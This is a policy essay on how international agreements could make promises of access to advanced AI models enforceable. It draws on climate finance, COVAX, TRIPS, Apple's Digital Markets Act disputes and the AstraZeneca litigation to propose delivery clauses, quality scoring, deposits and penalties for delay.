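Some promised access is much like climate finance. Leading states might promise funds, training or subsidized computing power, and they could overstate what they had provided in the same ways. For example, they could count their companies' ordinary sales abroad as access they had "mobilized", or report a loan for a data center at face value.

A loss of access to a model over the internet is in one respect easier to prove than a shortfall in climate finance, because a computer can check several times an hour whether the model answers. When the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, there was no doubt about which state was responsible or when the service had stopped. A shortfall in climate finance takes years to prove, because data reported under the UNFCCC's rules lag by three to four years. The OECD shortened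 the lag by asking donors for early data, but one donor's figures for 2023 and 2024 were missing, so the OECD estimated them.

In other respects, access to a service is harder to secure than a payment. Money that arrives two years late is still useful, but nobody can use last year's access today. Donors can also make up for each other's shortfalls. Development banks provided $12.6 billion more in 2022 than in 2021, almost half of the increase that took the total past $100 billion. If only one state controls a model, no one else can provide the missing access. A payment is also complete once the money arrives, whereas a leading state could switch a model on in time and switch it off a week later. A promise of access therefore needs an end date as well as a start date.

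Governments also do not run most of these models. A leading state could blame a late delivery on a company's decision, and the company could blame an order or an informal request from the government. In September 2026, Anthropic's latest model did not reach the British testers, and reports of a White House request took two weeks to emerge. Excluded states should not have to find out whether the company or the government caused a delay, so the leading state has to answer for both.

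### The parts of a promise that can be broken

The clause first has to name what will be delivered, because "advanced AI" would cover almost any chatbot. It can refer to a list of models, though that doesn't settle whether the named model is as good as it should be. The clause also has to fix a quantity, because otherwise a single login for a whole country could count as access.

The promise has to name each recipient and what that recipient is owed. According to the OECD, low-income countries received $9.6 billion of climate finance in 2024, about 7 percent of the total. Donors met the collective goal that year while giving these countries less than in 2022. The leading AI states could likewise meet a global target for AI access by serving a few large and friendly customers.

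Along with dates, the promise needs a rule on whether a surplus in one year can make up for a shortfall in an earlier one. Otherwise, a leading state could miss its quota one year, deliver double the next and claim to have delivered everything on average.

It matters that a promise names each debtor and its share. The OECD had to draw up its own list of developed countries because the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, does not define the group. A list of leading states in AI could be out of date within a few years. An agreement on access to AI could name the debtors when they sign and set a test for adding others later, such as how much computing power a state's companies own. A state that fell behind would still owe its share.

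The counting rule lists what is excluded, especially purchases and help promised earlier. Finally, the clause has to specify who reports. Recipients can provide useful evidence, but neither they nor the debtor should keep the official record.

### A vague pledge rewritten

A pledge modeled on the Copenhagen sentence might say that the leading states commit to a goal of jointly mobilizing access to advanced AI for all parties by 2030, in the context of meaningful restraint. No excluded state could prove that such a pledge had been broken. The version below is written so that lateness can be proved. It uses invented figures and covers one leading state, A, and one excluded state, R. AI companies measure use in tokens, which are fragments of words. The registrar is a technical body that neither side controls.

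1. From January 1, 2030 to December 31, 2034, State A shall give State R free use of every model listed in the annex, up to 10 billion tokens a day in total.
2. State A owes this access itself. Nothing that another state supplies reduces the debt.
3. Access that State R buys does not count, nor does any help that State A had promised before it signed this agreement.
4. The registrar shall test State R's access every hour, at the full quota. State A has delivered on any day when at least 23 of the 24 tests succeed.
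5. Every other day is a day of delay, whether State A, one of its companies or an accident caused it, unless the fault lay in State R's own network.
6. Once access has begun, State A may suspend it for security reasons for up to ten days in each calendar quarter. These are not days of delay.
7. Extra use on later days does not cancel a day of delay.
8. State A may withhold access for breach of the limits only after the agreement's inspectors have found State R in breach.
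9. The registrar shall publish the number of days of delay each month. The number becomes final after 14 days unless a party shows an error in the test records.

If State A switched on the service on March 1, 2030, it would be 59 days late. If it later shut the service down for 18 days within one quarter, as happened in June 2026, it would owe eight days of delay. Nobody would have to decide whether its security concerns were genuine. The drawback is that State A could shut the service down for up to 40 days a year without penalty, and may use those days for bargaining. Excluded states could ask for fewer days, but a leading state that found a dangerous flaw would then have to choose between paying the penalty and leaving the model on.

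Counting days in this way should also allow a smaller penalty. If the registrar caught 90 percent of real delays and wrongly penalized only 2 percent of punctual deliveries, a penalty of about $1.14 billion would be enough to deter the delay, down from $2.5 billion. These rates are guesses, and they depend on both sides accepting the annex. Most remaining disputes would probably be about which models belong in it.

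Leading states may refuse to sign anything this exact. In Antalya, a draft decision on climate finance contained 123 sets of square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Carbon Brief's *Slimmed-down climate finance text lands, with most substance gone* (2026) reports that the next version was cut from eleven pages to two. Vague wording often lets negotiators finish, so excluded states may have to give up some of the nine points above. They should hold on longest to the named debtor, the counting rule and the independent registrar, because the Copenhagen pledge had a round number and a date but lacked these three.

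## Telling real access from token access

The registrar in the last section's example tests whether State R's model answers, but not how well. If the annex listed a model that was already old, State A could switch it on on January 1, 2030, keep it running without a fault and owe nothing, while its own companies used a far more capable one. A penalty for lateness makes this kind of token compliance more tempting, because a leading state that loses money by missing a date will look for the least it can deliver on time.

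### Why a deadline draws effort away from quality

Contracts for commercial buildings often reward a builder for finishing on time, but contracts for home renovation rarely do, even though delays are common and can badly disrupt the owner's life. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, attribute the difference to what the customer can measure. Anyone can check a completion date, but a homeowner can hardly measure attention to detail or helpful advice.

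In their model, a builder on a fixed wage is content to work up to a certain number of hours, say 40 a week, and does not mind how he divides them. The homeowner can ask for 25 hours on care and 15 on keeping to the schedule, and will get both. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, the builder moves all his hours to the schedule, because time spent on care earns nothing extra. A job done with no care is worthless in this model, so the homeowner does best to offer no bonus.

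That result is extreme because the builder can swap one kind of work for the other without limit. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a milder version. If the customer can measure punctuality exactly and cannot measure quality at all, the best reward for a little more punctuality is

B₁ − kB₂.

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on punctuality, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on quality, and k is the amount of quality effort that each extra unit of punctuality effort displaces. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 15 and k is 0.4, the best reward is 4, below the 10 that punctuality is worth. If k is 0.7, the formula gives −0.5, so the customer should not reward punctuality. If hurrying made good work easier, k would be negative and the reward should exceed 10.

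The builder does decent work without a bonus, but a leading state may gain by delivering nothing, so if the penalty were dropped, the excluded states would probably get access that was both late and poor. They are better off copying the buyers of commercial buildings, who can set a deadline because they can also specify and monitor quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that homeowners may also go without deadlines because they keep changing the design, and each change would void the deadline. Excluded states that kept asking for changes to the list of models could give a leading state the same excuse for delivering late.

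### Vaccines close to expiry

Rich countries promised COVID-19 vaccines to poorer ones through COVAX, a global scheme for sharing doses. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, handled the deliveries, and its *One year on* reports that it delivered 340 million doses in December 2021. Recipients rejected more than 100 million doses that month, mainly because they would soon expire, the head of UNICEF's supply division told the European Parliament, according to The Jerusalem Post. Nigeria had to dispose of more than a million expired doses, and the World Health Organization called the offloading of such vaccines a "moral shame", Taipei Times (2022) reported.

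The figure of 100 million overstates the waste. Several countries rejected some of the same doses, and UNICEF considered only 15.5 million of them destroyed, according to Daily Sabah. Some recipients also lacked refrigerators, partly because COVAX's investments in them were months late. But recipients can wait for refrigerators if doses arrive six months before they expire rather than three weeks.

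By the end of 2021, the European Union had made 380 million vaccine doses available to poorer countries, of which 255 million had arrived. A penalty based on doses offered would have credited the EU with about 50% more doses than one based on doses delivered, and neither measure would have shown how soon the doses would expire. The donors may not have meant to unload old stock. A government that keeps spare doses until it is sure it won't need them will give away old ones without planning to, and a leading state that is cautious about its best models could likewise end up sharing only old ones.

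### Technology transfer on paper

Article 66.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, is an older promise. It obliges developed members to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries. A government can therefore meet the obligation by offering a tax break or a training program, even if no technology is transferred.

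Suerie Moon, then at Harvard, tried to measure the effect of TRIPS Article 66.2 from the reports that governments had filed. According to Intellectual Property Watch (2008), she found no agreed definition of technology transfer, and the WTO had no official definition of a developed country. One list had 30 developed countries and another had 60, but only 21 countries had submitted individual reports. In *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (2011), Moon found little evidence that the article had produced significant incentives beyond business as usual.

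The recipients have tried to narrow what counts. The LDC Group (2018), which represents the least developed countries, asked for a decision that developed members should report only incentives for transferring technology to those countries. Some developed members answered that technology is hard for governments to deliver because it is a matter of private contracts. TRIPS also requires a general review of how it is working, but according to *Towards a Development Oriented TRIPS Review Under Article 71.1* (2026), members have never carried one out.

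### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Unlike the vaccine donors and the TRIPS members, Apple faced a penalty, but it still spent more than two years arguing with regulators over what counted as access. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms, called gatekeepers, to open parts of their systems to competitors. The European Commission designated Apple as a gatekeeper in September 2023, and in January 2024 Apple announced that EU users would be able to get apps from rival stores. It also introduced a fee of €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million, according to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026). The developer of a free app with three million installations a year would have owed €1 million even if the app earned nothing, so popular free apps could hardly afford to use rival stores, although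 the stores were legal.

In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million over a different restriction, which stopped developers from pointing customers to cheaper deals outside Apple's store. Apple challenged the fine in court that July, as Reuters' *Apple takes fight against $587 million EU antitrust fine to court* (2025) reported. The company also relaxed the restriction and added new charges, including a fee of 5 percent for basic store services or 13 percent for the full set, according to heise online's *Digital Markets Act*.

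The latest terms date from August 18, 2026, and take effect on October 1. Apple (2026) replaced the installation fee with a 5 percent commission on digital sales in apps from outside its store, and set a 15 percent commission on purchases that customers reach through a link. Apple considers its disagreements with the Commission over these terms resolved. The Commission welcomed the changes and promised to monitor them. Free Press Journal's *Apple Changes App Store Fees In EU After Long Legal Battle* (2026) reported that the head of Aptoide, a rival store, thought ending the installation fee could make competition fairer, and that Epic Games, which has fought Apple in court for years, said the new fees violate the law.

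Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* argues that the charge on linked purchases largely repackages the fees that had broken the law. It also objects that the Commission negotiated the outcome in private, without a formal decision that competitors could challenge. It notes that the Commission imposed no periodic penalties after April 2025, although the commentator thought Apple had still not complied.

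The dispute over Apple moved from whether rivals could enter to what they had to pay, though Apple's fees may partly reflect real costs and its harshest critics are competitors and campaigners. An agreement on AI could have the same problem if it promised access but let the leading state set the price and conditions. A single fine followed by private talks also gave Apple little reason to hurry.

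### Forms that token access to AI could take

Nobody has yet tested a promise of this kind between states, so the forms in the table are inferences from these cases and from how companies sell AI.

| What the leading state delivers | What it can truthfully report | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| An older model | The service started on time | Give the same tasks to this model and to the best one sold at home |
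| A current model with a tight usage cap | Every ministry has an account | Use the full quota at the busiest hour |
| Slow service | Every request gets an answer | Time whole tasks, not just the first words of a reply |
| A model with functions disabled | It is the newest model | Try each function that domestic customers have, such as running code or using a web browser |
| Chips without power, spare parts or engineers | The hardware arrived by the due date | Run a large job on all the chips for a month |
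| Access that the leading state can revoke at will | Full service on the due date | No test on that date can show it |

Disabled functions are easy to overlook. A model that can only chat may give the same answers as one that can also operate software, but it can do much less work. The best protection against revocable access is to return the leading state's deposit in installments over the whole period of promised access.

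### What an older model costs

The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how much an older model is worth. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

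An excluded state that received the best agent of October 2025 about 13 months later would therefore complete about one-sixteenth as many of these projects as a customer with the newest model. More recent models can also be poor substitutes. Anthropic's table gives about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a state with either would complete about half as many as that customer.

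The two dates also allow a rough estimate for shorter delays. If the best score grew by a constant percentage, about 24 percent a month, a model six months behind would complete 27 percent as many projects as the newest one. If the score instead rose by the same number of points every month, the figure would be 57 percent. For a model three months behind, the figure would be 52 percent under the first assumption and 78 percent under the second.

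These ratios will not hold for long, because no score can pass 100 percent and older models will eventually catch up on this test. They also overstate the loss for simpler uses, such as translating a health leaflet, which an older model may do almost as well as a new one. But states that gave up developing their own AI probably did so to get access for harder work, where the gap is wide.

### Parity, maximum lags and acceptance tests

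Under a parity clause, the leading state has to give excluded states whatever its own domestic customers get, so nobody has to predict in 2027 what a good model will be in 2030. The EU imposed such a clause on Apple in March 2025, in decisions described in the European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings*. Apple must make nine iPhone functions work with other companies' devices free of charge. The solutions must be "equally effective" to Apple's own, without extra steps for the user, and other companies must get any new version of these functions as soon as Apple has it.

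The same decisions set deadlines for answering competitors' other requests, with a limit of 24 months for the slowest. That would be far too long for AI, where the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold in about half that time. If a developer disagrees with Apple's answer, an independent expert can propose a settlement within three months, but the settlement is binding only if both sides accept it. An AI agreement would need a ruling that binds the leading state even without its consent.

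A party can also satisfy a parity clause by giving less to everyone. heise online's *EU Mandates* reported that Apple planned to stop EU iPhones from sharing Wi-Fi passwords with Apple Watches rather than open the function to competitors. This was an early report, and the final change may have been narrower. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Apple withheld its new assistant, Siri AI, from iPhones and iPads in the EU and gave no release date. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act and said that regulators had rejected all its proposals. It still planned to offer the assistant on its other devices in the EU, according to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*.

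Leading states would lose more from this tactic than Apple. Apple could withhold a feature in Europe and still sell it in America, but a state bound to treat foreigners like its own customers would have to withhold a model at home too, which would hold back its whole economy. The greater danger is that the best models never go on general sale. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organizations, and a government could keep a model for its own agencies. The clause should therefore compare excluded states' access with that of any domestic user outside the armed forces and intelligence services, including companies that test models early. Leading states would resist this, and some of their security objections would be valid.

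A maximum lag is easier for leading states to accept. The agreement could let a leading state keep a new model to itself for three months, to repair its own systems, before it had to share it. By the rough estimate above, excluded states would lose between a fifth and a half of the model's value for difficult work during a three-month lag, but they would know the size of the loss in advance. The lag should be counted from the day anyone outside the developer first uses the model. If it were counted from public release, a leading state could extend it by postponing the release.

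Excluded states can also run acceptance tests, which a delivery must pass before it counts. They know best what they need, including performance in their own languages. But if a failed test brings them money, they have a reason to choose impossible tasks or grade harshly. It would be safer for them to submit a large set of tasks and for the registrar to pick some at random. The excluded state's service and a domestic customer's should do the same tasks, so that an impossible task counts against neither, and graders should score the results without knowing which service produced them.

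Leading states can cheat on tests as well. A company that recognized the registrar's requests could send them to its best model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. The registrar should therefore hide its tests among ordinary requests from real accounts. It also has to keep replacing the tasks, since companies can train a model on tasks they have seen.

Uptime guarantees are the simplest remedy. The earlier clause let one of the 24 hourly tests fail each day without the day counting as delayed, which would permit about 15 days of interruptions a year. A 99.9 percent uptime guarantee would permit less than nine hours. But uptime guarantees do the least to ensure quality, since a poor model can run without interruption. Uptime should therefore be only one part of a wider score.

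### Scoring a delivery

Suppose State A has posted a deposit, and $2 billion of it is due back for each quarter of full access. It switches on the service for State R on the due date. The model is several months old, the usage cap is below the promised amount, the service is sometimes slow or unavailable, and one function is missing. The registrar divides what State A delivered by what it promised:

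| Part of the promise | Promised | Delivered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test projects completed to a professional standard | 41.3% | 21% | 0.51 |
| Tokens a day | 10 billion | 6 billion | 0.60 |
| Hourly tests answered at normal speed | 100% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Functions available | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the four scores gives 0.22, so State A gets back $0.44 billion and loses $1.56 billion. If the amount returned had depended only on the starting date, State A would have recovered the full $2 billion.

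The method of combining the scores makes a large difference. Averaging them gives 0.70 and would return $1.4 billion. An average lets a leading state make up for a poor model with excellent uptime, which is cheap to provide. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder created nothing of value when he took no care, however fast he worked. Similarly, a model that can do none of the work is useless even if it never goes offline. Multiplying the scores reflects this, but it is harsh on small faults, since four scores of 0.97 multiply to 0.89. The agreement might therefore count any score of 0.95 or more as full marks.

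If the registrar used 400 test projects, chance alone could move the measured 21 percent by about four points in either direction, which would change the refund by roughly $80 million. Using 1,600 projects would halve the error, but grading that much professional work every quarter would be slow and expensive.

A less obvious weakness of multiplying the scores is that once a state has decided to deliver badly in some respects, it has less reason to deliver well in the others. Suppose supplying the older model is worth $0.6 billion a quarter to State A because it protects State A's lead. If the other three scores are perfect, supplying the older model cuts the refund by $0.98 billion, so State A should supply the newer one. But if those scores are as low as they are in the table, it cuts the refund by only $0.42 billion, and State A gains by supplying the older model.

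A minimum score would help. If any score below 0.5 counted as no delivery, State A would lose the whole $2 billion for the service in the table. But a state that expected to miss the minimum would have no financial reason to improve the service for the rest of the quarter, so shorter scoring periods, perhaps of a month, would work better.

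## Setting the penalty for each quarter of delay

Even with a refund tied to quality, the parties must decide how large the penalty should be for a quarter with no service, and whether it should be the same for the fifth such quarter as for the first. As in the one-quarter example, the leading state gains $1 billion from each quarter of delay, the excluded states lose $1.5 billion, and the judging body penalizes half of real delays. For simplicity, assume that it never penalizes an on-time delivery. By the earlier formula, the penalty for one quarter then has to exceed $2 billion.

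None of the AI proposals discussed so far contains a schedule of charges. The methods below come from construction and supply contracts, and the sums for AI are invented.

### Daily rates, caps and extensions

The owner of a hotel that opens late could sue the builder for the actual loss, but would have to prove it. Most building contracts avoid this with liquidated damages, usually at a daily or weekly rate, which the owner can deduct without proving any loss. *Damages for delay to completion* (2024), guidance from the British surveyors' institution RICS, suggests estimating the hotel's lost income and subtracting what the owner saves while it is closed. If 100 rooms would have been 70 percent full at £120 a night, and closure saves £3,400 a day in running costs, the rate is £5,000 a day.

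RICS finds roads harder to price, because the owner of a late road mostly suffers bad publicity. AI access is more like a road than a hotel, since its value is spread across a whole economy. The $1.5 billion would therefore be a figure that both sides agreed on in advance but neither could prove.

Glover's *Delay & Liquidated Damages* quotes a 2021 case in which Lord Leggatt, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, gave two reasons for setting damages for delay in advance. Doing so avoids costly arguments about the loss, and it limits what the contractor can owe. Many contracts also cap the total for the second reason. Buckinghamshire Council's *Property maintenance* (2021) terms charge a late supplier 2.5 percent of the price a week, up to 15 percent, so the charge stops rising after six weeks.

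Once late charges reach their maximum, a customer needs another remedy. A World Bank template for emergency supplies then allows the purchaser to end the contract, buy the goods elsewhere and bill the supplier for the extra cost. Excluded states could end their restraint, but they could not buy the same model elsewhere. A cap that suits a council ordering building materials could leave these states to choose between accepting further delay without further charges and letting the agreement collapse.

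The contractor also pays nothing for any period covered by an extension of time, which postpones the completion date because of events listed in the contract. RICS warns that the customer cannot deduct these damages at all if the contract never set a date. Excluded states would be in the same position if access were due "when AI is safe" rather than on a set date.

Some evidence from road building suggests that the size of the charge matters. Bajari and Lewis (2009), in *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, observed that standard highway contracts charge little for lateness, so contractors ignore most of the harm to drivers. A later version, under the same title, examined California contracts from 2003 to 2008, some of which were awarded partly on promised speed. Contractors finished those 30 to 40 percent faster than otherwise similar ones, and drivers gained more than California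 paid in higher prices. Part of that gain may come from choosing faster firms. Excluded states cannot make a similar choice because there are only a few leading states.

In *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk*, Lewis and Bajari used daily records from Minnesota road projects and found that contractors adjusted their effort according to what delay cost them. In their simulations, better-designed delay charges greatly reduced the harm to drivers without adding much to the contractors' risk.

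### Compensation or deterrence

Ordinary liquidated damages would not deter delay in the running example. If the leading state owes $1.5 billion for each late quarter, equal to the harm it causes, but pays only half the time, it loses $0.75 billion on average. It would still delay because it gains $1 billion from each late quarter.

The US government holds its own suppliers to this weaker standard. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.5*, liquidated damages "are not punitive" and must be a reasonable forecast of the harm. The rule allows more than one rate when the harm is likely to change over time, which would suit a model that loses value as it ages. But it doesn't allow a higher rate to make up for the many delays that go unpunished. American highway agencies get around a similar limit by adding a second charge. The *Technical Advisory* on such contracts separates liquidated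 damages, which cover the agency's extra costs, from a daily deduction based on what the delay costs drivers.

English courts have long been suspicious of agreed payments for breach that exceed the loss. By the early sixteenth century, creditors often secured a promise with a bond for far more than they could lose by its breach, and judges came to treat the bond as security for the real loss only. The modern rule, from the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), applies to secondary obligations, which arise when someone breaks a main promise. A clause imposing such an obligation is an unenforceable penalty if its burden is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in having the promise kept. The innocent party can then still claim the damages it can prove.

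The leading judgment rejected the old view that a clause is either an honest estimate of loss or a deterrent. A clause can be meant to deter and still be valid, although nobody has a legitimate interest in punishing for its own sake. The judges drew on two earlier cases. In a dispute over ships, the court upheld a charge of £500 for each week of delay even though the contract called it a penalty. In a 1915 case, a tire maker charged dealers £5 for every item sold below its list price. The maker lost far less than £5 on any one sale, but it had an interest in protecting its whole distribution system.

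By the same reasoning, excluded states have an interest in more than one quarter's use of a model, because they accepted the limits in exchange for timely access. A charge of $2.4 billion a quarter, 60 percent above the harm, would probably pass the English test. Taking $16 billion for one late day would be much harder to defend. Courts also start from a strong presumption that well-advised parties of similar bargaining power know best what is legitimate, according to Clifford Chance's *Landmark Supreme Court decision* (2015), which helps the case for enforcing the charge. A small state has less bargaining power than a superpower, but the penalty rule protects the party that pays, which here is the superpower.

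English law would apply only if the parties chose it, perhaps for the contract governing a deposit. Paying the deposit in advance would not avoid the rule, because the court accepted that a forfeited deposit can also be a penalty.

### The European Union's case against AstraZeneca

The European Union tried to add a penalty after a delivery was late. In August 2020 it ordered 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca. The contract included an estimate that all of them would arrive by the end of June 2021, but the company promised only its "best reasonable efforts". It delivered 30 million doses in the first quarter of 2021 instead of 120 million, and the contract provided no explicit remedy, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022).

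The EU sued AstraZeneca in Brussels over late COVID vaccine deliveries. The EU's lawyer asked for €10 per dose for each day of delay, plus €10 million per infraction (DW, *EU seeks fines for AstraZeneca over COVID vaccine delays*). The EU also wanted at least 120 million doses in total by the end of June.

On June 18, 2021, the court found that AstraZeneca had deliberately given priority to Britain by keeping a British factory's output from the EU. It ordered the company to deliver 50 million more doses, with 15 million due by July 26, 20 million by August 23 and 15 million by September 27, according to Cyprus Mail's *AZ says EU loses legal bid for more supplies by end June* (2021). The penalty was €10 for each dose not delivered by its deadline, so AstraZeneca could owe at most €500 million, according to the European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses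 to the EU* (2021).

The court had dropped the words "per day". If the first 15 million doses had come 30 days late, the company would have owed €4.5 billion under the EU's formula and €150 million under the court's. Under the court's formula, it would have owed the same amount after 300 days, so once it had missed a deadline it would have had no further financial reason to hurry.

Both sides told DW and other media that they had won. AstraZeneca had already delivered more than 40 million of the 50 million doses when the court ruled, and it delivered the rest by the end of June, so it never owed a penalty. We can therefore learn little from the order about whether the threat of a fine speeds up delivery.

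The two sides settled in September. The European Commission's *The EU and AstraZeneca agree on COVID-19 vaccine supply* describes a firm commitment to deliver the remaining 200 million doses by the end of March 2022, nine months after the original date. The EU would get 10 percent off the price of doses that were one month late, 25 percent off at two months and 40 percent off at three months or more. It also withdrew its claims for compensation. The penalty was modest and stopped growing after three months, so AstraZeneca would receive at least 60 percent of the price however late it delivered.

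The auditors found that four of the EU's 11 vaccine contracts expressly excluded liability for late delivery, while four of the more recent ones gave discounts for it. None of Britain's five early contracts penalized lateness, but four gave Britain priority. Priority seems to have been worth more than a fine when vaccine was scarce. A leading state's own citizens will have the same priority over excluded states if computing power is short, so the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh that advantage.

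### How long a deposit deters

Suppose the leading state has deposited $6 billion and, under the agreement, forfeits $2.4 billion of it for each quarter that access is late. The judging body rules once, when access starts, and either charges for the whole delay or misses it and charges nothing.

| Quarters late | Gain from delay | Charge if caught | Average charge | Result for the leading state |
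|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Loses 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 | Loses 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | Breaks even |
| 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | Gains 1.0 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | Gains 5.0 |

The deposit deters a delay of one or two quarters but not a delay of four or more, because the third quarter uses up the last $1.2 billion. It deters a state that is already two quarters late, perhaps through bad luck, less than the table suggests. A third quarter of delay would bring that state another $1 billion and add only $0.6 billion to its average charge, so it waits, and later quarters add no further charge.

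Raising the quarterly rate does not help, because the leading state can lose at most $3 billion on average, half of the $6 billion deposit, and it gains that much from three quarters of delay whatever the rate. A higher rate only uses up the deposit sooner. Eight quarters of delay would gain the state $8 billion, so if the body catches half of delays, the deposit has to exceed $16 billion to deter every delay of up to that length. If the body caught 90 percent of delays, which might be possible with the hourly tests described earlier, a deposit of about $8.9 billion would be enough. The parties could also require the leading state to top up the account, if whoever holds it can make the state pay.

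An agreement could instead make the whole $6 billion deposit forfeit on the first late day. This would deter short delays more strongly, since even one late quarter would then cost $3 billion on average. But like the Brussels order, it would do nothing to shorten a delay once the date had passed. The two sides could also end up disputing $6 billion over whether the service started at 11 p.m. or 1 a.m. At $2.4 billion a quarter, each late day would cost about $26 million, so a dispute over a day or two need not wreck the agreement.

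### A share of revenue that rises with delay

The leading state might also promise the excluded states a share of its AI companies' revenue that rises with each quarter access is late. If these companies have $200 billion in revenue a year and each late quarter adds half a percentage point to the share for five years, the excluded states would receive an extra $1 billion a year for each late quarter, or $5 billion in total if future payments count as much as present ones.

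This is far more than the $2.4 billion taken from the deposit, but the leading state has not yet paid any of it. Since the state gains $1 billion a quarter by waiting, the rising share deters delay only if the chance of payment exceeds 20 percent. If the judging body misses half of all delays, the state must be more than 40 percent likely to pay when it is caught. Governments also discount later payments. At 10 percent a year, with each payment made at the end of the year, the $5 billion is worth about $3.8 billion now, so the overall chance of payment must exceed 26 percent.

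Unlike a deposit, the share never runs out. Eight late quarters would add four percentage points, or $40 billion over the five years. The penalty also grows with AI revenue, so if that revenue doubled, each late quarter would cost $10 billion. A rate fixed in dollars at signing could soon be too small to matter.

However, the leading state has more reason to default as its debt grows. If refusing to pay would cost it $20 billion in lost trade and trust, it would pay what it owed for three late quarters but not for five. So an open-ended share also has a limit, set by the cost of default, and the excluded states cannot know what it is. The companies could also shrink the bill by booking AI revenue under other products, unless the agreement defined revenue carefully.

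Lenders use a similar device. One of the cases the UK Supreme Court reviewed concerned a loan to the Bank of Zambia that carried a higher interest rate while the borrower was in default. The judge in that case upheld the higher rate because a borrower in default is a greater risk. Excluded states could justify a rising share in the same way, since a leading state that has missed one date is more likely to miss another.

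It makes sense to combine the secured deposit with the rising share, which is unsecured but can keep growing after the deposit runs out. The share could start to rise in the third late quarter, when the $6 billion deposit is nearly gone. The remaining deposit adds $0.6 billion to the average charge for that quarter, so the share has to add only $0.4 billion, and an 8 percent chance of payment is enough. From the fourth quarter, the share has to provide the whole charge, and the chance of payment has to exceed 20 percent again. That is more plausible if the leading state already pays a basic share every year, because to default it would have to stop a regular payment in public.

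### When the reason for delay is safety

The most serious objection to any of these charges is that they might push a leading state to release a model it believes is dangerous. A developer that finds, a week before the due date, that its model helps amateurs make a pathogen should not have to weigh that risk against a penalty of $26 million a day.

One reply is that a charge only puts a price on delay, and a state with good enough reasons can pay it. Lawyers and economists call this efficient breach: when keeping a promise would cost a party more than the victim would lose if it were broken, everyone is better off if the party breaks it and compensates the victim. For this to work, the average charge should equal the harm. If the harm is $1.5 billion a quarter and half of delays go unpunished, the charge should be $3 billion a quarter. The leading state would then delay only if waiting were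 worth more than $1.5 billion a quarter to it.

The leading state counts only its own losses, so the charge for delay can lead it to release a flawed model. Suppose the release would cost it $0.3 billion and the rest of the world $5 billion. Waiting is worth $1.3 billion to the state, made up of the $0.3 billion loss it avoids and the usual $1 billion it gains from its lead. That is less than the $1.5 billion charge, so it releases the model.

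Efficient breach is also a poor fit when money cannot replace what was promised. English courts usually award damages rather than order a party to perform, but the UK Supreme Court noted an exception for unique things such as land and some ships. A model that only one state controls is unique in the same sense.

A better answer is to stop counting the delay toward the penalty while a real danger lasts, as building contracts do with extensions of time. The draft clause already lets State A suspend a running service for ten days a quarter without giving a reason. A longer suspension, or any delay to the start of service, should require a reason that someone can check.

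The rules for excusing delay could start from the World Bank's template for supply contracts, which excuses a supplier whose delay has an unforeseeable and unavoidable cause outside its control. Its examples include acts of the purchaser's own government. The supplier must report the problem promptly and look for other ways to perform. On that model, delay would stop counting toward the penalty if an excluded state blocked its own access, but a leading state could not excuse itself with its own export order. Otherwise, a government could cancel its own debt by issuing an order like the one that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026.

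The duty to look for other ways to perform suits AI well because a leading state that holds back its newest model can usually supply the one before it. The excluded states would then lose only part of the value of that quarter's access. The agreement could base the penalty on the difference in quality between the two models, measured by the scores from the previous section.

Prompt notice makes it harder to invent an excuse later. Fenwick Elliott's *Some thoughts on how the 2017 FIDIC contract deals with time* explains that the FIDIC contracts, widely used in international construction, allow extra time only in defined circumstances and only if the contractor gives notice. Howard Kennedy's *Table of FIDIC cases* (2023) records a Dubai appeal ruling that the 28 days for giving notice run from the event that causes the problem, not from the delay that follows. A leading state should likewise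 have to report a flaw within days of finding it, even if the due date is months away. Openness can also keep a dispute out of court. Janssen had delivered only a third of its promised doses by June 2021, the same fraction as AstraZeneca, but it told the European Commission about its difficulties and the Commission did not sue.

The leading state should carry the burden of proof when it blames a delay on safety, because it has the model and the test results. AstraZeneca accepted such a burden in its settlement, which excused it from the rebates only if it could show that a delay was beyond its reasonable control. Suppose a leading state claims safety every time it stalls, and a panel that puts the burden on that state wrongly accepts 30 percent of the false claims. The chance of a penalty falls from 50 to 35 percent, so the quarterly charge has to rise from $2 billion to about $2.9 billion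 to keep the expected penalty the same. If the excluded states had to disprove each claim without seeing inside the laboratory, the panel might accept 70 percent of the false ones. The chance of a penalty would then be 15 percent, and the charge would have to be about $6.7 billion.

A strict panel will sometimes reject a true plea, because the leading state may be unable to prove a danger without describing it, and a description of how to make a pathogen is dangerous. The panel would need a few members cleared to see such evidence. It could also look at what the leading state does at home, which is harder to fake. If domestic companies are using the model that is supposedly too dangerous to share, the plea is weak, though some risks, such as an attack on the leading state's own power grid, come mainly from foreign users.

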